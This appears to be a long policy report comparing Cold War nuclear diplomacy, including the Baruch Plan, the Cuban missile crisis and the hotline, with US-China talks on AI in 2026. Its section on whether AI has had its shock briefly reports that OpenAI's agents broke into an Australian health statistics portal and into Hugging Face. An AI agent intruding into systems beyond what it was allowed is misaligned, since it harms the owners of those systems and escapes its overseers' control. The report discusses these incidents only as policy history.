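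| American order: the authority takes over existing plants and builds others abroad | The United States hands over plants and know-how | Both: American bombs still exist, but much of the American lead has gone |
| American order: disposal of the bombs | The United States gives up its stockpile | The United States, if another country seizes a plant |
| Soviet order: ban and destruction | The United States destroys its bombs; the Soviet Union promises not to build any | The United States, which cannot check the promise |
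| Soviet order: control and inspection | All states admit inspectors | Either side, if the other has hidden a programme |

Each government proposed a sequence in which its rival would take the early risks. The consultants had reassured American readers that the existing plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so a breakdown would leave the country in a favourable position. The State Department published this assurance in March 1946, and Soviet officials could read it. Truman was blunter that July, writing to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

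The Soviet proposal to abolish the bombs first and agree on controls later had a matching defect. Soviet negotiators conceded that nothing guaranteed the second agreement. Still, the United States would not have been entirely defenceless, because its engineers would have kept their experience and, until the second agreement, presumably their plants. When the Soviet Union later proposed an amendment on destroying weapons, the Americans objected that it ignored the real danger, the nuclear fuel inside them, and the delegates could not even agree on what "destruction" meant.

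The United States could have proposed an intermediate timetable, for example by stopping production of new bombs on the day the uranium survey began. But its negotiators never offered more than a pledge to disarm once effective safeguards existed, and by early 1947 they may not have wanted the Soviet Union to accept the plan. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Wu cites, thought that the American army had by then shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked".

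### The vote and its aftermath

In the autumn of 1946 the Soviet Union moved a little towards inspection. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to its delegation, had warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers. Placing the bodies there would presumably have left the Soviet veto over any punishment intact.

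At the end of December the Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report based largely on the American proposals. Gromyko had asked again that morning for an early ban. But the report allowed a ban only as part of a comprehensive control treaty, according to press coverage in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

The vote was not binding, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch resigned. The Council failed to agree and in March 1947 returned the matter to the Commission, which produced a second report that September. The Council did not take it up because it was occupied with Palestine and the conflict between India and Pakistan. In the summer of 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports. That autumn the General Assembly backed the majority plan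 by 40 votes to 6, but this vote was not binding either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the Assembly suspended the talks that November. OSTI dates the plan's failure to early 1947.

### Weighing the explanations

The veto drew most of the argument at the time but was probably the least important reason the plan failed. Baruch wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over punishing violations, but punishing a great power that refused to submit would have meant war with it, whatever the voting rule. His demand allowed Gromyko to accuse him of attacking the UN Charter and avoid discussing whether the Soviet Union would let foreigners run its uranium mines. Bechhoefer concluded that Baruch had let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". In 1947 the Soviets offered to let the control body take some decisions by majority, and Wu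 thinks the Americans missed a chance to find out which ones. She blames Baruch's stubbornness, although he had left by then.

Sovereignty was a more serious obstacle. The authority's staff would have managed plants inside the Soviet Union, when the government hardly let foreigners travel there and regarded Western ignorance of the country as an asset. Foreign surveyors could have learned where the country was weak and what was worth bombing. Wu also mentions a possible bargain, in which the West would have recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere and Moscow would have relaxed its stand on inspectors. Nobody tried it, and the idea remains guesswork.

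Secrecy and espionage harmed the negotiations mainly through their effect on American politics. Early in 1946, investigators in Canada uncovered spies who had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union, and senators demanded assurances that the administration would release nothing before safeguards existed. The Commission's scientists therefore worked largely from what the United States had already published. They found no technical reason that control would be impossible, but the Soviet member could dismiss their conclusions as "hypothetical and conditional" because the information was incomplete. Some American officials also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime science, estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union needed three or four years, which was about right, while Groves thought it needed twenty. Wu argues that the longer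 estimates encouraged Washington to believe it could get control on its own terms.

Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Some forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was an interested party, but his recollection fits the dates. It also suggests that the plan's order of steps and Stalin's decision are partly linked as explanations, since a ruler who expects his rival to stay armed has every reason to arm. A better timetable would have tested whether Stalin could be persuaded, though nothing in the Soviet papers suggests that he could.

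Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to defeat the plan. They are more interested in how far it got. Proposals that would normally look naive became official American policy, which they attribute to a highly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. Some hard-headed people backed the plan for cynical reasons, and the support did not last. By mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American.

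Boudreaux and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, take a less hopeful view of the episode. According to Hatz, they draw the usual lesson that the plan looked to the Soviet Union like an attempt to cement American dominance. This lesson fits the transition to international control better than the final arrangement. Once the plan was fully working, no country would have owned bombs, bomb fuel or the plants to make them, and the consultants told their own government that it would lose nearly all of its advantages. But the Soviet Union would have had to trust that the plan would reach that stage, and to deal with an authority set up by a UN in which it regularly lost votes.

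### An international monopoly for AI

Some writers now want a similar authority for AI. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Campaigners have also called for a "Baruch Plan for AI". The name is unfortunate, because the consultants proposed the international authority, while Baruch added the demand that gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse.

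All of these proposals face the same problem as the 1946 plan. If every country first stopped training more capable models while the new body was being set up, American companies would keep the best existing systems and China would have agreed to stay behind, which is roughly what the Soviet Union objected to. If the American companies instead handed their models to the international body first, the United States would give up the lead that Trump has vowed to keep, in return for a promise that nobody was training a model in secret.

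Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that states would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty under their proposal, and that it has no modern precedent. They reply that the technology may require a solution on this scale. They may be right, but Baruch said much the same about the bomb, and agreement on the danger did not settle when either side should disarm. Hausenloy and his co-authors set political feasibility aside. They describe where governments might end up and leave open the order of steps for getting there.

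Two differences make the sequence harder for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. A government that paused first might therefore fear falling further behind every month. The consultants of 1946 could also expect a country that seized a plant to need about a year to build a usable arsenal, but a government that seized a data centre containing a finished model could use the model at once. However, Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did then, and that their interests are less completely opposed.

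*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that states resist giving up authority even when doing so would be in humanity's interest, and it recommends designing agreements to make this easier. It also describes the loss of authority as largely symbolic. That underrates what was at stake in 1946, when the United States would have lost its main counterweight to the larger Soviet army and the Soviet Union would have given up its only route to a bomb. An international monopoly on AI would take away something governments value for their economies as well as their armed forces.

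The blogger Signore Galilei doubts that a monopoly is the right aim, and suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that a single powerful body may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. A narrower agency would ease the sequencing problem, because each government would risk less at every step, but it would leave more of the danger under national control. Governments accepted that tradeoff in 1957, when they created an IAEA that owned no uranium mines and left existing bombs with the countries that had them.

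## What settled the Cuban missile crisis, and must AI diplomacy wait for a similar shock?

The IAEA did not limit the superpowers' arsenals, and five years after its founding those arsenals nearly caused a war. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Most of his advisers at first favoured bombing them. He decided instead to stop Soviet ships from delivering more weapons, and announced this on television on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. The missiles left within weeks, and the following summer the two governments signed their first nuclear agreements. Some people who work on AI policy conclude that rivals will not accept limits until something has frightened them.

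### Two letters and a private meeting

On 26 October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggested that Soviet military specialists would no longer be needed in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he broadcast a second message, asking the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well. Kennedy answered only the first letter. Extracts in a later State Department memorandum show that Khrushchev had only hinted that the weapons in Cuba might be removed, but Kennedy's reply treated this as an offer to remove them under UN supervision, and accepted. In return, Kennedy would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion once the UN had arranged adequate checks.

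Kennedy negotiated over the missiles in Turkey through his brother Robert, the attorney general, who met the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, alone that night. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, told Moscow that the president was ready to agree to withdraw the missiles but needed four or five months to do it. Kennedy could not say so publicly, because NATO had formally decided to put the missiles there and an announcement would tear the alliance apart. Apart from the brothers, only two or three people in Washington knew.

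Robert Kennedy's account was more guarded. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, a digest of its crisis documents, he told Dobrynin that there could be no deal, then added that the missiles would be gone in four or five months. He crossed out the remark about the missiles in his report to the secretary of state.

Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's public terms on 28 October, but it is hard to know how much the secret concession mattered to him. *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) reports that he had told his colleagues that morning, before Dobrynin's report arrived, that they must retreat. He already had enough reason to, since an American spy plane had been shot down over Cuba and Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, was warning him that an invasion was almost inevitable. Yet in a confidential message to Kennedy the same day, Khrushchev maintained that all his proposals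 had taken the promise about Turkey into account (*Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). By then he had an interest in getting that promise in writing. Robert Kennedy kept the letter overnight and handed it back because it described an exchange. Robert Kennedy did confirm to the ambassador that there was an "understanding", so long as nobody connected it with Cuba (Dobrynin, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, 1962).

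The United States kept its promise to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but about a month late. The missiles were obsolete, but the Turkish army saw them as a sign of American commitment and wanted something in return. The United States offered more military aid, early delivery of fighter-bombers, and patrols by missile submarines in the Mediterranean. It also removed the Jupiters from Italy to make the withdrawal from Turkey less conspicuous. The last missile in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Pentagon lawyer in charge of the operation did not know the reason for it, and his superior had told him not to ask. The trade was not fully disclosed until 1989, when President Kennedy's former speechwriter admitted that he had edited it out of Robert Kennedy's memoir.

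### A stage and a go-between

Kennedy's advisers expected the UN to provide inspectors and a forum for winning over world opinion. The Security Council provided the forum. It met from 23 to 25 October on complaints from Cuba, the Soviet Union and the United States. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, held the presidency that month. Zorin (1962) cabled Moscow that he would vote against the American draft resolution and that he expected both the American and the Soviet drafts to be vetoed. On 25 October the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, demanded that Zorin say whether there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and displayed the photographs. Zorin himself had probably not been told about the missiles.

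The photographs embarrassed the Soviet Union on television, but the Council decided nothing. *Telegram from Soviet Deputy Foreign Minister Kuznetsov and Ambassador to the UN* (Kuznetsov and Zorin, 1962) reported on 30 October that Ireland wanted the Council to reconvene and settle how to inspect the dismantling. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1962* lists the Council's next meeting at the end of November, on the appointment of the Secretary-General. Stevenson at least had evidence that his own government had collected about a rival, whereas in September 2026 the Council relied largely on the companies involved for evidence.

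The acting Secretary-General, U Thant of Burma, had more influence than the Council. At the request of dozens of mostly non-aligned countries, he wrote to Kennedy and Khrushchev on 24 October and asked them to suspend the quarantine and the arms shipments for two or three weeks. The Americans objected that work on the missile sites could continue, and Zorin, the Soviet ambassador, complained that Thant had not condemned the quarantine. Khrushchev overruled Zorin and accepted.

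Late that night, before he knew of Khrushchev's answer, Kennedy thought of using Thant again. Some Soviet ships were still heading for Cuba, and he wanted Khrushchev to be able to stop them without appearing to have "crawled down". The next morning Stevenson gave Thant a typed page, which Thant sent to Moscow almost word for word as his own appeal, and Khrushchev agreed to hold the ships back. Kennedy also had a reserve plan, which he never needed, for Thant to publicly propose the exchange of missiles in Cuba and Turkey if the private offer failed.

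Dorn and Pauk set out to restore Thant's reputation, and they may give him slightly too much credit, since many Soviet ships had already begun to turn back on the afternoon of 24 October. But the record of Kennedy's conversations supports their main point. On 25 October he told the British prime minister that he did not want to fight a Russian ship while Thant was trying to arrange for the Russians to stay away. As a go-between, Thant gave each leader a reason to wait that neither could easily have accepted from the other.

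### Counting missiles at sea

Khrushchev had agreed to let the UN verify the dismantling in Cuba without consulting Castro, who was furious. Thant flew to Havana on 30 October and met Castro twice, but Castro rejected any inspection as a violation of Cuba's sovereignty. The Americans were also reluctant to be inspected. When Kennedy's advisers discussed a reciprocal arrangement in November, Robert Kennedy doubted that they could persuade the public to accept an inspection of Florida, according to the State Department's *Summary Record of the 26th Meeting of the Executive Committee*.

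Verification began with aerial photographs. Kennedy (1962), in *Radio and Television Remarks on the Dismantling of Soviet Missile Bases*, announced on 2 November that they showed crews crating the missiles and destroying the fixed installations. But photographs of an empty site could not show where the missiles had gone. Thant suggested that the Red Cross inspect ships. Both superpowers accepted the idea at first, but it ran into trouble over who would pay to charter vessels for the inspectors. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet negotiator, offered a simpler solution, in which his government would name the ships carrying the missiles out and American warships could come alongside to count the missiles.

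The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* describes the inspections. Moscow named nine ships, and the inspections were to begin on 8 November. Several ships did not follow the agreed route, so the US Navy had to search for them. An American crew hailed the *Volgoles* with the message "Show me your missiles, please. I must see them." The Soviet crew refused. Two destroyers followed the ship through the night, and in the morning the crew rolled back a canvas cover. On another ship, the *Labinsk*, the crew said that everything was on deck and told the Americans to see for themselves.

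The counts confirmed that 42 missiles had left, the number Kuznetsov had declared. But on 30 October American military chiefs had estimated that there were at least 72 in Cuba, a figure that included longer-range missiles that had never arrived. Counting the declared missiles could not prove that no others remained, so the United States kept flying over the island.

Nobody counted the nuclear warheads. When asked about them, Kuznetsov said any warheads in Cuba would leave with the missiles, and Kennedy later told reporters only that the Soviet government had stated they were gone. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts that the Soviet shipments had also included short-range nuclear weapons, and American officials did not know how many had arrived. The checks worked best for large objects on an open deck and hardly at all for the small warheads that made them dangerous.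 An inspector of AI would have a similar problem, because chips fill buildings but model weights fit on a few disks.

### Bombers and an unsigned pledge

Kennedy and Khrushchev left the word "offensive" undefined in the letters that settled the crisis, though Kennedy's quarantine proclamation had listed bomber aircraft among the forbidden weapons. Khrushchev had promised to remove the arms that Kennedy "described as offensive", and in early November Kennedy insisted that these included the IL-28, a light bomber. Khrushchev called this a new demand and argued that the planes were too easy to shoot down to be much of a threat. On 12 November he gave his "gentleman's word" that the bombers would leave later. Kennedy wanted them out within thirty days, and American negotiators threatened a more drastic quarantine. Khrushchev gave in on 20 November, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine the same day.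 A U.S. Navy photograph from early December shows bombers in crates that a Soviet crew had opened at sea so that American aircraft could see inside.

American admirals had wanted to add submarines to the list, but Washington settled for a Soviet assurance that there would be no submarine base. An agreement to withhold "dangerous" AI models would invite the same quarrel over what to include, probably many times, because developers release new kinds of system far more often than militaries acquire new kinds of bomber.

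The American pledge not to invade became weaker as the weapons left. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) promised peace in the Caribbean if all offensive weapons stayed out under adequate verification and Cuba did not export communism by force. Castro refused to admit inspectors, so nobody could fully meet the first condition. American negotiators also refused to sign a pledge, because that would have made it a treaty and required the Senate's approval. Khrushchev protested in December that he had carried out his side ahead of time, and that the American side could not be "as clearly demonstrated" because it was a long-term commitment. He was right, since observers could see that the missiles had left but could not confirm that the United States would never invade.

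Talks on a formal text failed. On 7 January 1963 the two governments wrote to Thant that they had not resolved every problem but that the Security Council need not spend more time on the matter (quoted in Thant, 1963, *Letter dated 8 January 1963 from the Secretary-General*). The State Department memorandum later described the understanding on Cuba as implicit and "never formally buttoned down".

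| Term | Public in 1962? | How the other side could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles leave Cuba | Yes | Aerial photographs; counts on ships at sea |
| Soviet warheads leave Cuba | Yes | It could not; the United States took Moscow's word |
| IL-28 bombers leave Cuba | Yes | Counts on ships at sea |
| The United States lifts the quarantine | Yes | Obvious to any ship's captain |
| The United States does not invade Cuba | Yes, with conditions | Only by waiting |
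| Jupiter missiles leave Turkey | No | No agreed inspection |

Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained mostly over weapons that could be photographed and counted, and each could order his own forces to move them. Khrushchev could promise to withdraw the missiles because Soviet officers controlled them, but he could not promise inspections in Cuba because he did not control Castro. Private companies hold most of the frontier AI models, so an American president who wanted to trade one away would first have to gain control of it.

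### Did talks achieve nothing before the crisis?

McGuire makes the case for "crisis first" in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026), drawing on his work on Russian arms control in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China under President Biden. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced "zero substantive results" before the missile crisis. Nine months after the crisis, the two countries had signed both the hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. McGuire thinks the crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility, and that Chinese leaders have never had a comparable experience.

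The dates after the crisis are right, and part of the explanation probably is too. In his confidential letter of 28 October, Khrushchev warned that a similar crisis might happen again and that the two sides could not put off dealing with its causes. In his public message of the same day, he asked to continue talks on banning nuclear weapons, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records.

The nuclear powers had already made progress on limiting tests before the Cuban missile crisis. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a system to detect nuclear tests. That November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. After more than a hundred tests in 1958, they carried out none in 1959. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed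 two weeks later.

In December 1959 both superpowers also signed the Antarctic Treaty, along with ten other countries. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, and lets each of these countries send observers to any station at any time. McGuire could answer that the pause was only a set of separate announcements, which collapsed, and that giving up weapons in Antarctica was a small concession. Both answers are fair, but they leave him with the narrower, true claim that the superpowers had signed no binding agreement on their own nuclear weapons.

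The history of the test ban fits his argument less well. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Soviet Union rejected it, then accepted a treaty of the same scope the following July. The crisis may well have made the Soviet Union more willing to sign, but years of unsuccessful talks had already produced most of the terms, including the exemption for underground tests, which avoided the dispute over on-site inspections.

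Other things changed between the two summers. Khrushchev's quarrel with China became an open break, which gave him less reason to consider Chinese objections to a test ban, and public alarm about radioactive fallout had been growing for years. With only one case, we cannot separate these causes from the fright of the missile crisis. Other frights have not had the same result. American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin in October 1961, and no nuclear agreement followed. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly dismissed a false warning of an American attack, and weeks later Soviet forces readied real weapons during a NATO exercise. The INF Treaty came four years later, under a different Soviet leader.

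Much also depends on what counts as a result. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, writes in a May 2026 opinion piece for Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, that the superpowers took more than a decade after the crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. He and McGuire are presumably measuring different things, since nine months is the time to the first signatures, and SALT I, the first ceiling on missile launchers, came nearly ten years after the crisis.

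The hotline didn't limit any weapons. If it counts as substantive, then so should the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should decide on any use of nuclear weapons. That statement followed five years of unofficial discussions, according to Brookings, rather than a crisis. McGuire regards it as sensible but thinks it required too little of either country to serve as a model for harder agreements, which could also be said of the hotline.

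### Has AI had its shock?

Two obvious candidates for such a shock came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian health statistics portal in June and Hugging Face in July. In response, the Security Council met, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents. But no government accepted a limit on frontier AI.

Neither breach frightened leaders as much as the missiles had. For thirteen days in 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev personally had to make decisions, often within hours, that could have killed millions of people. In 2026, company engineers dealt with the agents, and most politicians learned of the breaches after they were over. Australia's prime minister disclosed the June intrusion in late September. Leaders have less reason to change course when they hear of a danger after it has passed, with little visible harm, than when they have spent days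 wondering whether their cities would survive.

The breaches also gave rival governments nothing to exchange, since they involved no equivalent of a missile that one side could ship home. An American company's agents had attacked a Franco-American company and an ally's website. China had neither caused the breaches nor suffered from them, and could reasonably see them as a failure of American industry.

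Beall suggests a third candidate. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system, and he thinks this "made the stakes real" before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. No one had to suffer a disaster to learn what Mythos could do, but each government may also have learned how useful such a model would be.

A nuclear accident may be a better comparison than a nuclear standoff. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) wrote of avoiding "an AI Cuban Missile Crisis (or Chernobyl)", and the two events led to different kinds of agreement. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Neither limited reactors or bombs. The AI incident channel looks like a small version of the first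 convention, which is roughly what one would expect after an accident.

### Waiting for a disaster

McGuire lists waiting for a shock as one of three options and rejects it, because it gambles American security on a disaster terrible enough to change Chinese minds. He prefers to put pressure on China through export controls. Brundage and Werner also want an agreement before any crisis. They fear that China's leaders might invade Taiwan sooner or attack the chip supply if they came to see American AI as a threat to their rule. The AI equivalent of the missile crisis could then be an ordinary war between nuclear powers.

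Waiting for a similar shock is also risky, because the 1962 crisis came close to ending in war. On 27 October the American military chiefs formally recommended a massive air strike within two days, followed by preparations for an invasion. According to the State Department summary, the CIA had reported on 18 October that some of the missiles were already operational. Soviet crews might therefore have fired any that survived the strike. If Kennedy had agreed to it, the test ban later attributed to the crisis might never have happened. Nobody can ensure in advance that an AI crisis would stop short of disaster and leave people able to learn from it.

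Even if McGuire is right that rivals need a fright, governments have work to do before it comes. The governments of 1963 could move quickly because they had a draft treaty and negotiators who had spent years on the subject. Governments facing an AI emergency would want similar preparations in place, such as an agreed definition of a serious incident or a tested method of checking a data centre.

A harder objection comes from China. When Beall told a counterpart in Beijing how long nuclear coordination had taken after the missile crisis, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark by an unnamed person, but McGuire similarly reports that Chinese military strategists have argued that arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline.

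The argument is historically weak for the agreements that followed the crisis. The hotline and the test ban did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up with the American arsenal by around 1970, and its later collapse had economic and political causes that no treaty created. The argument is slightly stronger for the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many missiles as the United States. But an official in Beijing who believes the argument will not see 1962 as the moment when two rivals became sensible. That official might see a frightening AI incident as a reason to catch up faster, so that China would not have to negotiate from a weaker position.

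## What have the United States and China agreed about AI, and does the nuclear hotline fit it?

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed that humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold an official dialogue about AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. None of this limits what either country may build. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis carried text rather than speech. Washington and Moscow had it working ten weeks after they signed the agreement, but it is unclear whether anyone can use the AI channel ten weeks after Trump and Xi agreed on it.

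### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first of the AI talks that Biden and Xi had promised six months earlier. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about controls on chip exports. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI questions. China apparently treated the meeting as more about its relations with the United States than about AI safety.

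That November, Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear specialists often asked why they should take up AI when they had so many other problems. The statement covers only the decision to use a weapon, so both countries remain free to use AI in early warning or to advise the people who decide. A wrong answer from AI in either role could be almost as dangerous.

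Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, but they appear to have issued no joint text on it. The American account of the May and November meetings comes from remarks by Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) and Rediff (2026). The American account of the September meeting comes from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account comes from foreign ministry statements in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and from Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen.

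| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two countries will "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models from non-state actors | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November; a channel for "AI incidents" |
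| Shenzhen, November | Humans will always take part in military decisions that SI makes, and SI will not be autonomous in major military actions | The two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

Bessent described the May agreement in terms close to non-proliferation. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he also said there would probably be no talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own practices and values into the result and then "roll those out to the world". These remarks are unlikely to have made the talks more attractive to Beijing. Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

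Bessent had expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks. In July the two governments had still not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, Quartz (2026) reported. China wanted technical rather than political talks and planned to spend another month choosing which ministries to send. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, negotiated for twelve hours in Manhattan. Bessent announced "an incident line" the next day. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, he said officials would then define protocols for critical threats, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

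The September texts match closely, except that the White House says both leaders agreed to use "SI", while the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". The leaders' remarks differed more. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China's summary of the talks also mentioned jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. After the summit Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the two governments planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between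 their armed forces.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to go beyond a hotline and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel, but VOA, the American state broadcaster, noted that he did not say whether it was operating. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents therefore met in Shenzhen on 19 November amid a new dispute over AI technology.

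If Bessent's account of that meeting is right, the agreement goes well beyond the statement of 2024. But it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Xi's published remarks did not mention military decisions. Bessent's sentence also contains two different rules, one that humans take part in every military decision and one against autonomy in major military actions. A naval gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and the American government had not published its own account by the next day, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

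It is also unclear whether the dialogue has taken place. The Korea Times took the promised exchange by November to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If both governments count that meeting, they kept to the timetable, though perhaps without the technical talks that China had wanted in July.

### What the Cold War agreements required

Before the 1963 hotline agreement, the Soviet embassy handed its telegrams to a Western Union messenger. Ambassador Dobrynin later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The agreement gave Washington and Moscow a cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and teleprinters printed the messages. Using text gave translators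 time to work and meant that no leader had to react to a tone of voice. Each government promised to keep its end running and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, American carriers in the Mediterranean launched aircraft, and President Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the planes were going to the ship's aid. An AI incident channel would have much the same purpose, letting one government explain a sudden action that the other could see and might misread. Johnson had the advantage that Soviet ships nearby could watch where the planes went. Leaders could also use the hotline simply to complain, as President Carter later did about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

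The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 specified when the United States and the Soviet Union had to communicate. Each had to notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. Both also had to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if either could create such a risk. Each had to announce missile launches that would go beyond its territory towards the other. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so neither side has had to report such a detonation, but launch notices became routine.

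Since the late 1980s much of this traffic has gone through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the superpowers agreed to create in 1987. Their staff work around the clock and send short messages in fixed formats. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) argues that agreeing on similar formats for AI would at least make governments work out technical and procedural questions they have so far avoided.

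Ruhl proposes an AI version of the 1971 agreement, which could include notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. When he wrote, an executive order required American companies to tell the government about the largest training runs. Trump has since revoked it, so Washington would have less information to share. Governments announced missile launches mainly to prevent false alarms, because the other side could see the launches on radar. Radar cannot detect a training run, so notice of one would give a competitor new information.

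The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for the everyday behaviour of American and Soviet warships, which had been following each other closely, sometimes colliding, and occasionally pointing their guns at each other. The agreement banned mock attacks and the disruption of the other navy's formations, and it required spy ships to keep a safe distance. It also required advance notice of exercises that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents and complaints. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the two governments cut off most other military contacts, and the number of serious incidents fell.

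These rules had limits. In 1988, Soviet ships in the Black Sea deliberately bumped two American warships that were exercising what Washington considered a right to pass through Soviet waters. No code of conduct could settle the governments' disagreement about that right.

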